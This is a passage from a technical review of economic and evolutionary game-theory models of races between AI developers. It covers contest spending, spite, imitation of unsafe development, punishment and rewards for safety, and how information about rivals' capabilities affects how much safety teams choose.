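So far, all developers in the population have competed in the same race. In many industries, firms compete in separate small markets but learn from firms in all of them. Suppose there are Z developers, who race in randomly chosen groups of n. A deviator hurts only the n − 1 rivals in its own race, but its survival depends on how well it does relative to all Z − 1 other developers.

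A non-deviator in a race meets the deviator with probability (n − 1)/(Z − 1). The payoff of those that don't meet it stays the same, whatever the deviator invests. The stable investment x is therefore the value of y that maximises

Π(y; x, …, x) − ((n − 1)/(Z − 1)) · Π(x; y, x, …, x)

At y = x, one more unit of investment raises the deviator's expected winnings by rV(n − 1)/(n²x) and lowers each rival's by rV/(n²x). The two effects, with the second weighted by (n − 1)/(Z − 1), must together equal the cost of 1:

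(rV(n − 1)/(n²x)) · (1 + 1/(Z − 1)) = 1

x = (r(n − 1)V/n²) · Z/(Z − 1)

The first part of the formula is the Nash investment, which selection multiplies by Z/(Z − 1). *Evolutionarily Stable Preferences in Contests* (Leininger, 2008) restates the same formula, which Hehenkamp and colleagues proved. If Z = n, the formula reduces to rV/n.

For races between two developers, with V = 100 and r = 1, the results are:

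| Population (Z) | Investment of each | Total investment in each race |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 100 |
| 4 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| 10 | 27.8 | 55.6 |
| 100 | 25.3 | 50.5 |

The races in the table are all the same size, and only the number of developers outside the race changes. With 100 developers, as in Han and co-authors' model, investment is within about 1 percent of the Nash level, so spite has little effect. This does not show that spite is also unimportant when three or four companies make up an entire industry.

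Population size, Z, also limits how far total investment can exceed the prize, V. At the largest r for which a definite amount of investment is stable, the total is V · Z/(Z − 1). Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, finds the same average total in all-pay auctions, however many developers compete in each. With Z = 4, developers together spend up to a third more than the prize, and with Z = 100, up to about 1 percent more.

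Ireland suggests that Z can represent how much attention people pay to direct rivals when they judge a developer, rather than a head count. If direct rivals receive a share ρ of the attention, the effective population is Z = 1 + (n − 1)/ρ. Suppose three AI developers compete, and their investors give equal weight to comparisons with the other two and with companies in unrelated industries. The effective population is then 5, and each developer would invest 27.8 instead of 33.3. Past results can have a similar effect, because an investor who remembers how a company did before the deviation gives less weight to the damage it has just suffered.

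The pressure on AI developers to beat their rivals would then depend mainly on whom their investors, staff and imitators compare them with. A fund that must choose among a few AI laboratories puts strong pressure on each to beat the others, while a fund that could as easily buy shares in a drug company creates less. Ireland warns that managers find it harder to learn from other markets than from their own, because they have to work out how another industry's practice would apply to theirs. This is a reason to expect comparisons with direct rivals to count for more.

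### An investment that never falls below the average

Schaffer's condition covers only deviations from a situation in which everyone behaves alike. For r = 1, Duffy and colleagues prove the stronger result that a developer investing x = V/n earns at least as much as its rivals earn on average, whatever those rivals invest. They call such a strategy "unbeatable on average" and credit the idea to Alex Possajennikov.

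When r = 1, every unit of investment brings in the same expected amount, V divided by total investment. If the total is less than V, each unit makes a profit, and developers that invest more than the average earn more. If the total is greater than V, each unit makes a loss, and those that invest less do better. Now let one developer invest V/n. If its rivals' average, A, is below V/n, the total is below V, and the developer has invested more than they have while investment is profitable. If A is above V/n, the total is above V, and it has invested less while investment loses money. In both cases it comes out ahead. Its lead over its rivals' average profit is

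(n − 1)(V/n − A)² / (V/n + (n − 1)A)

which cannot be negative, because it contains a square. It is zero only if the rivals also invest V/n on average. No other amount has this property, since a developer that invests anything else falls behind when all its rivals invest V/n.

A developer only has to know the prize and the number of developers to follow this strategy. It doesn't have to predict or even observe what its rivals do, whereas a profit-maximiser has to adjust whenever its rivals change their investment.

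But the strategy doesn't guarantee first place. Suppose one of three developers invests 33.3 and its rivals invest 80 and 10. It loses 6.3, while its rivals lose 15.1 and 1.9, an average of 8.5. It therefore does better than the average but worse than the more cautious rival. It can never finish alone in last place, which is enough if selection removes the worst performer. Beating the average may not be enough if investors put all their money into the most successful company.

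Duffy and colleagues note that Possajennikov's proof for more than two contestants covers values of r up to 1. The guarantee can fail at higher values. With r = 1.4, the stable investment for three developers is 46.7. If one rival invests 65 and the other invests nothing, a developer that invests 46.7 loses 8.1, while its rivals lose 1.8 on average. So when selection would lead developers to spend more in total than the prize is worth, a developer can no longer rely on the stable amount to protect it against every combination of rival investments.

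### Developers that want to win

Selection may also act on what developers care about. Founders who badly want to beat their competitors may stay in business longer than founders who want a good return, and each group would invest accordingly. Leininger studied this possibility in 2008 for two-player contests with r = 1.

Suppose two developers compete for a prize of 100, and one maximises its own profit while the other maximises its lead in profit over its rival. In equilibrium, the first invests 22.2 and the second 44.4. The second wins two thirds of the time and earns 22.2, twice the 11.1 that the first earns. This is partly because the first expects its rival to spend heavily and so invests less than the 25 it would invest if both maximised their own profit.

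Both would have earned 25 if both had maximised profit, so the size of the population matters here too. In a large population, profit-maximisers mostly meet one another and earn 25 each, so the occasional competitive developer, which earns 22.2, falls below the average. In a population of two, the competitive developer earns more than its only rival.

Leininger proves that selection on preferences leads to the same investments as selection on investment itself, for every population size Z. In his model, two developers that each give weight α to reducing the other's profit invest (1 + α)V/4. This matches the stable investment only when α = 1/(Z − 1). With Z = 2, a developer values reducing its rival's profit by one unit as much as raising its own by one unit. The weight α falls to a third with Z = 4 and to about 1 percent with Z = 100.

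In this version, developers respond rationally to one another, and selection determines which kinds of people run them. Nobody has to copy an investment that lowers profit. The profit-maximiser retreats only if it recognises what kind of rival it faces, which seems plausible when the heads of rival companies often speak in interviews.

Ireland reaches a similar result for firms that choose how much to produce. In his model, even profit-minded shareholders appoint managers who care about sales, because an aggressive manager makes rivals produce less. In every finite population, selection would favour even more aggressive managers than these shareholders appoint.

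### Whether a losing strategy can spread

One objection to the prediction that developers spend more than the prize is worth is that, if everyone is losing money, there is no clear reason to copy the developer that loses least. *Imitative learning in Tullock contests* (Sano, 2006) addresses this objection by modelling the imitation explicitly.

In each period of Sano's first version, some contestants reconsider their investment and copy one of the highest earners. Occasionally someone tries a random amount. When these experiments are rare enough, contestants almost always invest rV/n each, the amount given by Schaffer's condition. Imitation can lead to higher spending than is possible under evolutionary stability, because the imitation result holds for every r up to n. With r = 3 and a prize of 100, three contestants would invest 100 each, or 300 in total.

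Sano considers this implausible, since even a contestant that understands nothing else knows it can avoid a loss by investing nothing. He therefore changes the rule so that contestants copy the highest earner only if it didn't lose money. If everyone lost money, those who reconsider stop investing. The new rule makes no difference when r is 1 or less, because the stable investment makes no loss. When r is greater than 1, total spending above the prize no longer lasts. In the long run, either each contestant invests V/n, so that the total equals the prize, or nobody invests.

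Under Sano's second rule, with three contestants and r = 1.5, everyone starts by investing 33.3 and breaks even. One contestant then tries 35 and makes a tiny loss, while the others lose about 0.8 each. Nobody is now worth copying, so each contestant stops investing when it reconsiders. Once all have stopped, one tries a small investment and takes the whole prize, and the others follow. Sano thinks contestants would be quick to experiment when nobody is claiming the prize. If so, they would spend most of their time investing 33.3. A large fee for starting again could keep their investment at zero.

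Sano's argument is convincing if imitators can see what a strategy earns on average. To keep his model simple, he gives each contestant a share of the prize, which removes luck from the results. But in a race with a single winner, the winner usually makes money. If three developers invest 50 each for a prize of 100, the winner makes a profit of 50 and the other two lose 50 each. An observer who studies only the winner sees a profitable company, although the strategy loses 16.7 on average. Imitators would need to see many races, or study the losers as closely as the winner, before Sano's second rule could restrain them. They may not see many races, because a race to build the first very powerful AI might happen only once.

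Imitation also requires contestants to see one another's spending. Sano notes that this may not be possible when, for example, they compete by bribery, and that people who learn only from their own results might reach a quite different outcome.

Ireland raises a related objection about bankruptcy. He imagines four firms in two separate markets. In the first market, a deviator loses 1 and its rival loses 10, while the two firms in the second market earn 2 each. The other three firms average a loss of 2, so the deviator has done better by Schaffer's measure. Yet it would be strange for the two profitable firms to copy a company that has just gone bankrupt. Ireland therefore counts only deviations that the deviator itself can survive.

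How much this changes depends on how survival is defined. For firms that choose how much to produce, Ireland requires a profit of at least zero, which stops competition once all firms break even. For all-pay auctions, he rules out only investments that would lose money even if the developer won, which hardly helps. With a prize of 100 and pairs drawn from a population of four, each developer invests 100 half the time and a random amount between 0 and 66.7 otherwise. Each invests 66.7 on average, as it would without the restriction, so the pair still spends 133. If the two developers are the whole population, both invest 100 every time and lose 50 each on average.

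The result for a Tullock contest changes under the stricter condition that a deviator must expect at least to break even. Suppose again that n = 3 and r = 1.5. If every developer invests 33.3, one that raises its investment would gain on its rivals but expect a loss, so its behaviour could not spread. One that lowers its investment would fall behind its rivals. Total investment is then 100, the same as under Sano's second rule.

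The disagreement is therefore about whether a developer can expect to lose money and still survive long enough for others to copy it. A shopkeeper with no savings cannot, but a laboratory whose investors cover its losses for ten years might, particularly if they keep supporting it because it is ahead. When r is 1 or less, neither objection changes the prediction. Three developers with r = 1 would still invest 33.3 each instead of 22.2, since they break even at 33.3.

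### What the losers pay

Leininger revisited these results in 2019 and argued that developers who spend 150 on a prize of 100 may not be overspending. He considered contests in which the losers provide the prize. A government creates such a contest when it protects one industry at the expense of others, because the other industries pay whether or not they fought the policy.

Suppose the winner of a three-way race gains 100 and the two losers lose 50 each. The difference between winning and losing is then 150, or nV/(n − 1) in general, which Leininger calls the *transfer value*. A profit-maximiser in this contest invests as though the prize were 150. With r = 1.5, the Nash formula gives 50 each, the same as the evolutionarily stable investment in the ordinary contest for 100. Leininger proves that Nash investment in the transfer contest always equals evolutionarily stable investment in the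 ordinary one. Total investment under evolutionary stability therefore never exceeds the transfer value, even in an all-pay auction.

He then argues that the transfer value is the right measure in nature, which is a closed system. An animal that wins food takes it from a stock the others could have eaten, so each loser is worse off by its share of the winner's gain.

Leininger's result is useful for calculating stable investments, but it changes only the standard of comparison, not the amount developers spend. If the losers in an AI race pay nothing to the winner, three developers that invest a total of 150 for a prize of 100 still lose 50 between them.

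If the losers do pay the winner, their losses are already part of their payoffs, and a modeller should count the prize as 150 from the start. Selection on relative payoff would then raise total investment to r times 150, or 225 with r = 1.5, which again exceeds the difference between winning and losing. Counting the losers' payments removes the overspending only if relative payoff is used to represent those payments. The overspending remains if developers both lose money to the winner and have to outperform one another to survive.

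Some of the prizes in AI are probably transfers. When a search company's users move to a rival's AI system, the company loses much of what the rival gains. But a company that uses AI to discover a new medicine may take little or nothing from other AI developers, in which case the ordinary prize better measures what they are competing for.

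## How safe and unsafe development spread by imitation

In the models so far, developers choose how much to spend. In the race model of Han and colleagues, which several later papers build on, they instead choose whether to take safety precautions, and they learn by copying whoever does better. We can use this model to work out when careless development would spread even though every developer would earn more if all were careful.

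### The payoffs in one race

Two developers race through W rounds. In each round they share a benefit, b, from the products they have built so far, in proportion to their speed. A safe developer pays a cost c and advances one step, while an unsafe developer pays nothing and advances s steps. The payoffs for one round are:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer gets | b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
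| Unsafe developer gets | sb/(s + 1) | b/2 |

With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, a safe developer gets 1 against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one, while an unsafe developer gets 2.4 and 2 respectively. Skipping safety earns more in every round, whatever the rival does. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) point out in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* that the single round isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because two unsafe developers each get more than two safe ones. The reason to be careful is that a developer that always skips safety has probability q of a later setback that wipes out everything it has earned.

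The final prize, B, plays the role that V played in earlier sections, and developers that finish together split it. Han and colleagues measure success by the average payoff per round. Two safe developers take W rounds and each get half the prize, or B/(2W) per round. An unsafe developer needs only W/s rounds, so if it wins alone it gets sB/W per round, as *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) explains. If two unsafe developers tie, each gets sB/(2W) per round.

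A developer can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be *conditionally safe*, starting safe and then copying its rival.

### How a strategy takes over

The developers belong to a population of Z, usually 100, and each one's payoff is its average over races with all the others. From time to time, one developer compares itself with another chosen at random and copies its strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−λ · (other's payoff − own payoff)))

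where λ measures how strongly payoffs influence copying. With λ = 0.01, a developer copies another that earns 50 more with a probability of 62 percent, and one that earns 50 less with a probability of 38 percent. Developers therefore make mistakes, and a strategy can spread for a while even when it does worse.

Very occasionally, a developer also tries a strategy at random. The newcomer's strategy then either spreads to the whole population or dies out before anyone tries something else. The chance that it spreads to everyone is its *fixation probability*:

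1 / (1 + Σ_{i=1}^{Z−1} Π_{j=1}^{i} e^(−λ · D(j)))

Here Π stands for a product, and D(j) is the newcomer strategy's average lead when j developers use it. If payoffs have no influence (λ = 0), the fixation probability is 1/Z, or 1 percent in a population of 100.

In a race with a final prize of 10,000 over 100 rounds, s = 1.5 and q = 0.7, two safe developers get 50 each per round, ignoring the small round benefits. An unsafe developer averages 45 against a safe one, who gets nothing, and 22.5 against another unsafe one. A lone unsafe developer in a safe population earns less than the others, so safety passes Schaffer's test from the previous section. But copying errors can still help unsafe development spread, and once 18 of the 100 developers are unsafe, they earn more than the safe ones. With λ = 0.01, a single unsafe newcomer has about a 1.7 percent chance of taking over the whole population.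 Safe developers earn more than unsafe ones only once 83 of the 100 are safe, and a single safe newcomer has about a 2 in a million chance of taking over. Over a very long time, this population would be unsafe about 8,000 times as often as it would be safe.

A simpler calculation gives the same direction. To take over, a strategy has to pass through every mix, from one user to all but one, and the average of these mixes is half and half. In a large population, the strategy that earns more against an even mix therefore has the higher fixation probability. Game theorists call it *risk-dominant*. Strategy A is risk-dominant over B if

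Π(A against A) + Π(A against B) > Π(B against A) + Π(B against B)

where Π is now the payoff of the first strategy named.

### Three thresholds when the final prize dominates

If the race is short and the prize is large, the benefits from each round hardly matter. Developers who are either always safe or always unsafe then have the following payoffs per round for B = 10,000, W = 100 and s = 1.5. A safe developer with an unsafe rival gets approximately nothing.

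| Setback probability (q) | Two safe developers, each | Unsafe developer with a safe rival | Two unsafe developers, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 120 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 75 | 37.5 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 45 | 22.5 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 15 | 7.5 |

Developers earn more when all are safe than when all are unsafe if

B/(2W) > (1 − q) · sB/(2W), so q > 1 − 1/s = 0.33

All-safe is a Nash equilibrium if a developer with a safe rival would not gain by becoming unsafe:

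B/(2W) > (1 − q) · sB/W, so q > 1 − 1/(2s) = 0.67

Imitation favours safety if the safe strategy is risk-dominant:

B/(2W) > (1 − q) · (sB/W + sB/(2W)), so q > 1 − 1/(3s) = 0.78

Han and colleagues derive the first and third thresholds, and the second follows from the same payoffs.

When q is below 0.33, unsafe development spreads and also gives developers the highest payoff, because the time it saves outweighs the risk. When q is between 0.33 and 0.67, developers face a prisoner's dilemma. At q = 0.5, for example, two safe developers get 50 each. Either could get 75 by switching to unsafe development alone, but if both switched, each would get 37.5.

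When q is between 0.67 and 0.78, a profit-maximiser has no reason to abandon safety if everyone else is safe. Imitators still drift towards unsafe development in the long run, because it needs far fewer copying errors to take over. Above 0.78 they drift towards safety, but universal unsafe development remains a Nash equilibrium until q is almost 1. At q = 0.9, unsafe developers earn only 7.5 each, but a developer that switched to safety alone would lose every race and earn even less.

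Han and colleagues call the ranges below 0.33, between 0.33 and 0.78, and above 0.78 the innovation, dilemma and compliance zones, and argue that only the dilemma zone needs regulation. They also find that conditionally safe developers don't change the thresholds. Such a developer falls behind an unsafe rival in the first round and never catches up, even though it then moves just as fast. Copying an opponent's last move is a good way to sustain cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where one bad round does little harm, but in this race one bad round is enough to lose the whole prize.

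The innovation zone depends on measuring payoffs per round. That measure suits developers that can start another equally valuable race as soon as they finish. If there is only one race and the date of victory doesn't matter, two unsafe developers gain nothing by finishing early. If payoffs are totalled over the whole race instead, the three thresholds become 0, 0.5 and 0.67. Safety is then better for developers at any risk above zero, and the innovation zone disappears. A developer that values earlier success somewhat would fall between these two cases.

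### Fewer developers to copy, or more in each race

With 100 developers, the even-mix rule is nearly exact. For a smaller population, adding up the leads in the fixation formula gives the threshold

q > 1 − (Z − 2) / ((3Z − 2) · s)

For s = 1.5, imitation favours safety when the probability of a setback is above 0.78 with 100 developers (Z = 100), 0.87 with four, and 0.90 with three. With two developers, imitation never favours safety, because the unsafe developer earns more on average than its safe rival unless a setback is certain. Spite in Tullock's contest has the same cause.

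A larger race has a similar effect. If n developers meet in each race, the point at which all-safe pays developers more stays at 1 − 1/s, but Han and colleagues find that imitation favours safety only if

q > 1 − 1 / (n · H_n · s), where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n

For n = 5 and s = 1.5, this is 0.94, and the dilemma zone covers well over half of all possible values of q. A single unsafe developer can take the prize from any number of safe ones, and a bigger group is more likely to contain an unsafe developer.

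### Long races

In a race of a million rounds, a prize of 10,000 adds almost nothing to the payoff per round, so developers mainly compete for the benefits from each round. With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, developers get a higher payoff when all are safe than when all are unsafe if 1 > 2(1 − q), or q > 0.5. Always safe is risk-dominant over always unsafe if 1 + 0.6 > (2.4 + 2)(1 − q), or q > 0.64.

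The full model also includes a probability that others discover an unsafe developer in a given round. A discovered developer loses that round's benefit, and a safe rival collects all of b. In the short race, two unsafe developers would each lose only 2 out of a possible 77 per round even if detection were certain. In the long race, a detection probability of one half makes the always-safe strategy risk-dominant at every q, although when q is below 0.33, developers would earn more if all were unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators of long races may sometimes need to encourage risk instead of restraining it.

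They reach the same conclusion without detection, but on weaker grounds. Under their payoffs, the conditionally safe strategy is risk-dominant over always unsafe above q = 0.25, below the 0.5 at which safety starts to benefit all. However, these payoffs leave out the setback risk to a conditionally safe developer that has switched to unsafe work to match its rival. If that developer faced the same risk as its rival, the threshold would be 0.5, and imitation would no longer make this strategy too cautious.

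Throughout the model, "better for all" means a higher average payoff for the developers, so harm to users or the public counts only if it reduces that payoff. A regulator that included such harm would want safety at lower values of q.

Whether to use the thresholds for short or long races depends on how near the prize is. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, thought that AI able to do everything people do would probably take very long to build, while self-driving cars would surpass the average driver much sooner. If developers believe a decisive prize is a few years away, the short-race thresholds describe their incentives better, even if they already earn money from products.

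### Punishing unsafe developers and rewarding safe ones

Developers may be able to influence one another without a regulator. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds a punisher to the short race, a developer that always develops safely. If its rival skips safety, the punisher reduces the rival's speed by *d* from the next round on, but its own speed falls by *a*. It might do this by reporting the rival to the authorities or the media, or by refusing to work with it.

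Suppose both lose the same amount of speed, so a = d. If d is at least s, neither developer makes any further progress, and the punisher strategy is risk-dominant over always unsafe whenever q is above 1 − 1/s. Punishment then removes the bias towards unsafe development from the whole dilemma zone. A smaller d lowers the threshold less. If R is the number of rounds the slowed unsafe developer needs, punishing is risk-dominant when

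q > 1 − 1 / (s + 2W/R)

For s = 1.5, W = 100 and d = 0.75, the unsafe developer moves at half its former speed and needs about 132 rounds. The threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.67.

In this example, the punisher cuts its own speed from 1 to 0.25. It was going to lose to the unsafe developer anyway, so it gives up only a share of the small benefits from each round. This is why Han and colleagues find that even very inefficient punishment can improve safety in a race, whereas in ordinary social dilemmas punishment promotes cooperation only if it harms the punisher much less than the person punished.

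But punishers can't keep a population safe forever. When no developer is unsafe, punishers earn the same as developers that are always safe but never punish, so the non-punishers can gradually replace them by chance. Unsafe development can then spread again until punishers return.

Punishment that slows the punisher only slightly can also suppress unsafe development that would have made the whole population better off, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Suppose punishing reduces the punisher's speed by 0.1 and the unsafe developer's by 1. The punisher now moves at 0.9 and its rival at 0.5, so the punisher wins the prize, worth about 90 per round. Punishing is then risk-dominant over unsafe development at every q, including values at which speed is worth the risk. At q = 0.1, two unsafe developers would get 67.5 each, while two punishers get 50 each.

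Rewards work differently. A rewarder is always safe and adds d to the speed of a safe rival, at a cost of a to its own, perhaps by sharing knowledge or staff. It is risk-dominant over always unsafe if

q > 1 − (1 + d − a) / (3s)

If helping slows the helper by 1.5 and speeds up the recipient by 3, two rewarders each move at a speed of 2.5, and the threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.44. But a developer that accepts help without giving any does better than a rewarder, so these free-riders replace rewarders. Free-riders are safe, but unsafe developers replace them, and then rewarders can spread again. Rewarders are rarely common, but they allow a return from unsafe to safe development.

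In the dilemma zone, punishment usually reduces unsafe development at least as much as rewards do. The exception is when a reward slows the giver a lot but speeds up the recipient much more. In the innovation zone, punishment that slows the punisher only a little can suppress worthwhile fast development, while rewards do not. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, and strong sanctions when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products. This advice is hard to apply to AI because people who want more regulation and people who want less disagree mostly about the size of the risk.

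A later paper, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), proposes a scheme meant to work without knowing q. Developers may promise to be safe, and only those that break their promise are sanctioned. In Han's summary, a company could also refuse to commit without being punished. This protects worthwhile risk-taking, but it works only if enough developers expect to benefit from committing.

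### Objections to the model

Developers in this model always do safety work, never do it, or follow their rival, whereas in the models of Armstrong and Jensen and their co-authors they could choose how much to do. Han and colleagues say that they limited the strategies to keep the model simple, but the limit matters a great deal for one of the thresholds. All-safe is a Nash equilibrium above q = 0.67 because a developer's only alternative is to skip safety in every round and bear the full risk. A developer that skipped safety only once in 100 rounds would finish slightly ahead of a safe rival and take the whole prize, with a setback probability of about q/100. If this were allowed, all-safe would not be an equilibrium even at q = 0.9. It could remain one if a tiny lead improved the odds of winning only a little, as in a Tullock contest with low r.

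The model also assumes that nobody gets the prize if the winner has a setback. If a safe developer that came second could collect the prize instead, it would expect 60 per round against an unsafe rival at q = 0.6, more than the 50 it gets against a safe one. Developing safely would then be the best reply to an unsafe rival. Letting the runner-up collect the prize may be realistic when an accident ruins one company and leaves the market to another, but not if the accident ends the market or causes a ban on the technology.

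Most objections concern the assumption that risk is private. In the incentives paper, Han and colleagues defend it by arguing that danger from AI, compared with climate change, falls more on individual developers and users than on everyone together. This seems right for a faulty product but wrong for a system that escapes human control. In the first paper, they had also tested shared risk by making a setback also take some or all of a safe rival's payoff, and the thresholds for short races did not change.

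The test is narrow because a safe developer that loses to an unsafe one has only its small round benefits left, so it has very little to lose in a disaster. The calculation also leaves out the risk that two unsafe developers impose on each other. If a setback to either destroyed the payoffs of both, each would keep its payoff with probability (1 − q)² instead of 1 − q. Developers would then do better if all were safe from q = 0.18 upwards, instead of from 0.33. In long races, where the safe developer has more to lose, Han and colleagues find that sharing the risk makes unsafe development spread more easily. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a related conclusion for forward-looking rivals, because a loss that hits everyone cancels out when each decides whether to move first (a later section examines shared catastrophes).

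Another objection, from Stafford and Trager (2022) in *The IAEA Solution*, a draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is that the framework leaves out strategic choice and assumes that natural selection can weed out unsafe developers. The first criticism is fair, because developers that think ahead, rather than only imitate, can make agreements and threaten to resume the race if a rival breaks them, as the states in Stafford and Trager's own model do. The second applies to only some of the results, because in a short race selection weeds out the safe developers for most values of q.

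Fernández Domingos and Han partly answer this by calculating the Nash equilibria of a newer version of the game. At each of the three risk levels they study, imitation leads to a strategy that is also a Nash equilibrium. Foresight would therefore not make a single developer abandon that strategy, although it might still help several developers switch together.

### Unsafe openings and other extensions

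In the newer version, a race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine. The prize is 100, b, c and s are as before, and developers count their total payoff. Speed no longer shortens the race, so it helps a developer win but saves neither of them time. Two safe developers expect 59 each and two unsafe ones expect 68(1 − q) each, so both do better by being safe once q exceeds 0.13. With only the two unconditional strategies, all-safe is a Nash equilibrium when q is at least 0.52, and all-unsafe is one when q is at most 0.92, so either can last between these values.

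Fernández Domingos and Han then add a strategy that starts unsafe and afterwards copies its rival. Against an always-safe developer, it skips safety once, stays half a step ahead and wins with almost no risk. Even with q = 0.9, its expected payoff is about 97, compared with 59 for an always-safe developer facing another. Always safe is therefore not a Nash equilibrium at any of the risk levels they study. A finer choice of safety would similarly undermine it in the original model.

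With 100 developers and strong selection, imitation usually leads to always unsafe when q is below 0.2, to the unsafe opening when q is between 0.2 and 0.6, and to conditional safety when q is above 0.6. The unsafe opening hardly improves safety when it is common, because two developers that both start unsafe keep copying each other's unsafe choices. When conditional safety is common, unsafe development almost disappears.

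Conditional safety does well because, in this version, only a developer that wins or ties can suffer a setback. At q = 0.9, a conditionally safe developer that meets an unsafe one stays half a step behind and gets an average payoff of 16.6. The unsafe winner averages 11.8, because it usually loses everything. The follower is also unsafe in every round but the first, but it avoids the setback by finishing second. It would lose this protection if unsafe development could also ruin a developer that was behind. Fernández Domingos and Han developed the four strategies to interpret an experiment with people, and *Humans Are More Diverse* uses their predictions as a benchmark for language models (a later section covers both).

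Other extensions add people outside the race. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) has separate populations of commentators, users, developers and regulators, whose members copy only others in their own population. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) compares evolutionary predictions for users, developers and regulators with the choices of language models in those roles. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users decide whether to adopt AI systems and how closely to monitor them. In that model, developers remain safe only if the punishment for unsafe work is at least about as large as the cost of safety, and users who rely on trust persist only if the cost of checking is low. A punishment of that size would barely deter unsafe work in the short race described above, where safety costs 1 per round and an unsafe developer that beats a safe one gains about 100 more per round than it would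 by being safe and tying.

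## Dividing effort between speed and safety

Developers can choose any level of safety between none and full, for example by deciding how many weeks to test a system before release or how much compute to spend on making it safe. In most Nash models that include this choice, competing developers choose less safety than would be best for them all. A recent model of firms that sell AI products has the opposite result, because customers and regulators make the firms pay for accidents.

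### How much safety a racing team gives up

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each of n teams has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level σ between 0 and 1. As before, the team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and a team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 after a disaster. The winner's AI works with probability σ and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is high, differences in capability usually decide the race, so cutting safety helps little.

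Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. In the symmetric equilibrium, all teams choose the same σ, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, there are two effects:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth σ to the team and a rival's win is worth (1 − e)σ, so it gains eσ · ε/μ.
- The team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. This costs it ε/n.

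In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives

σ = μ/(ne), or 1 if μ/(ne) is greater than 1

With μ = e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 when there are two teams and 0.2 when there are five, so the probability of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent. If two teams both chose 0.8 and one dropped to 0.7, its chance of winning would rise from 50 to 59.5 percent and its expected payoff from 0.40 to 0.42. If both chose 0.5, a cut of 0.1 would improve a team's chance of winning by the same amount but lower its expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.24. If both teams were fully safe, each would expect a payoff of 0.5, twice what it gets in equilibrium.

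More teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and a team suffers from its own lack of safety only if it wins. Cutting safety still improves its chances by the same amount however many rivals it has. According to Gan's summary, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that dividing an industry's fixed resources among more firms shifts their effort towards speed.

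These high risks depend on μ. At μ = 1, a team that drops all precautions can overtake even the most capable fully safe rival. Two teams with e = 1 would take no risk if μ were 2 or more. Lower enmity also reduces risk, because a team that doesn't mind losing has little reason to risk a disaster to win. Armstrong and colleagues suggest using joint projects and shared technology to reduce enmity, merging teams, and directing research towards methods where cutting safety brings little advantage.

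*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models two competing economies that each care about their own capability minus a multiple of their rival's, and finds that both reduce safety to the lowest workable level. But their payoffs include no loss from a disaster, so safety only slows them down, and each would choose the minimum even without a rival. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model keep some safety because they would lose their own prize in a disaster.

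### When knowing more raises the risk

Now suppose each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. In equilibrium, it chooses

σ = x/(e(n − 1) + 1), or 1 if this is greater than 1

With two teams and e = 1, a team with a capability of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.1, and one with 0.9 chooses 0.45. A weak team rarely wins, so it seldom suffers from its own lack of safety, and a small cut in safety raises its low chance of winning by a large proportion. Stronger teams then have more reason to cut safety too, because the weaker teams' larger cuts bring all the scores closer together, so the same cut overtakes more rivals. If μ = 1, even the strongest possible team chooses only 0.5, the level every team would choose if nobody knew any capabilities.

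If every team knows all capabilities, only the gap Δ between the two most capable teams matters. The second team can overtake the leader only by choosing a safety level below σ − Δ, where σ is the leader's safety level. Winning that way would be worth at most σ − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)σ. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/e without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With e = 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the probability of disaster is 70 percent.

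The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following probabilities of disaster for two teams with e = 1:

| Importance of capability (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

If each team knows only its own capability, a disaster is likely only when the winner, and therefore every team, is weak. This becomes much less likely as μ rises. If teams know everyone's capabilities, a disaster is likely whenever the top two are close, whether they are strong or weak. Knowing everyone's capabilities is therefore more dangerous at high μ.

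With less enmity, the risk can instead be lower when teams know each other's capabilities. At μ = e = 0.5, the risk is 78 percent when two teams know only their own capabilities and 67 percent when they know both. Extra teams can reduce the risk when capabilities are private and μ is high, because a weak team is then less likely to win. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3 percent for two teams and about 1.3 percent for five.

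In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to the no-information case, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. That case is less realistic now that developers test their systems on public benchmarks. Secrecy might still reduce the risk in some races, but Armstrong and colleagues warn that it makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

The danger of public information also depends on the assumption that the most capable team always wins when safety levels are equal. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption for a race between two states. They use a logit rule with a decisiveness parameter, m. With m = 6, a state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time.

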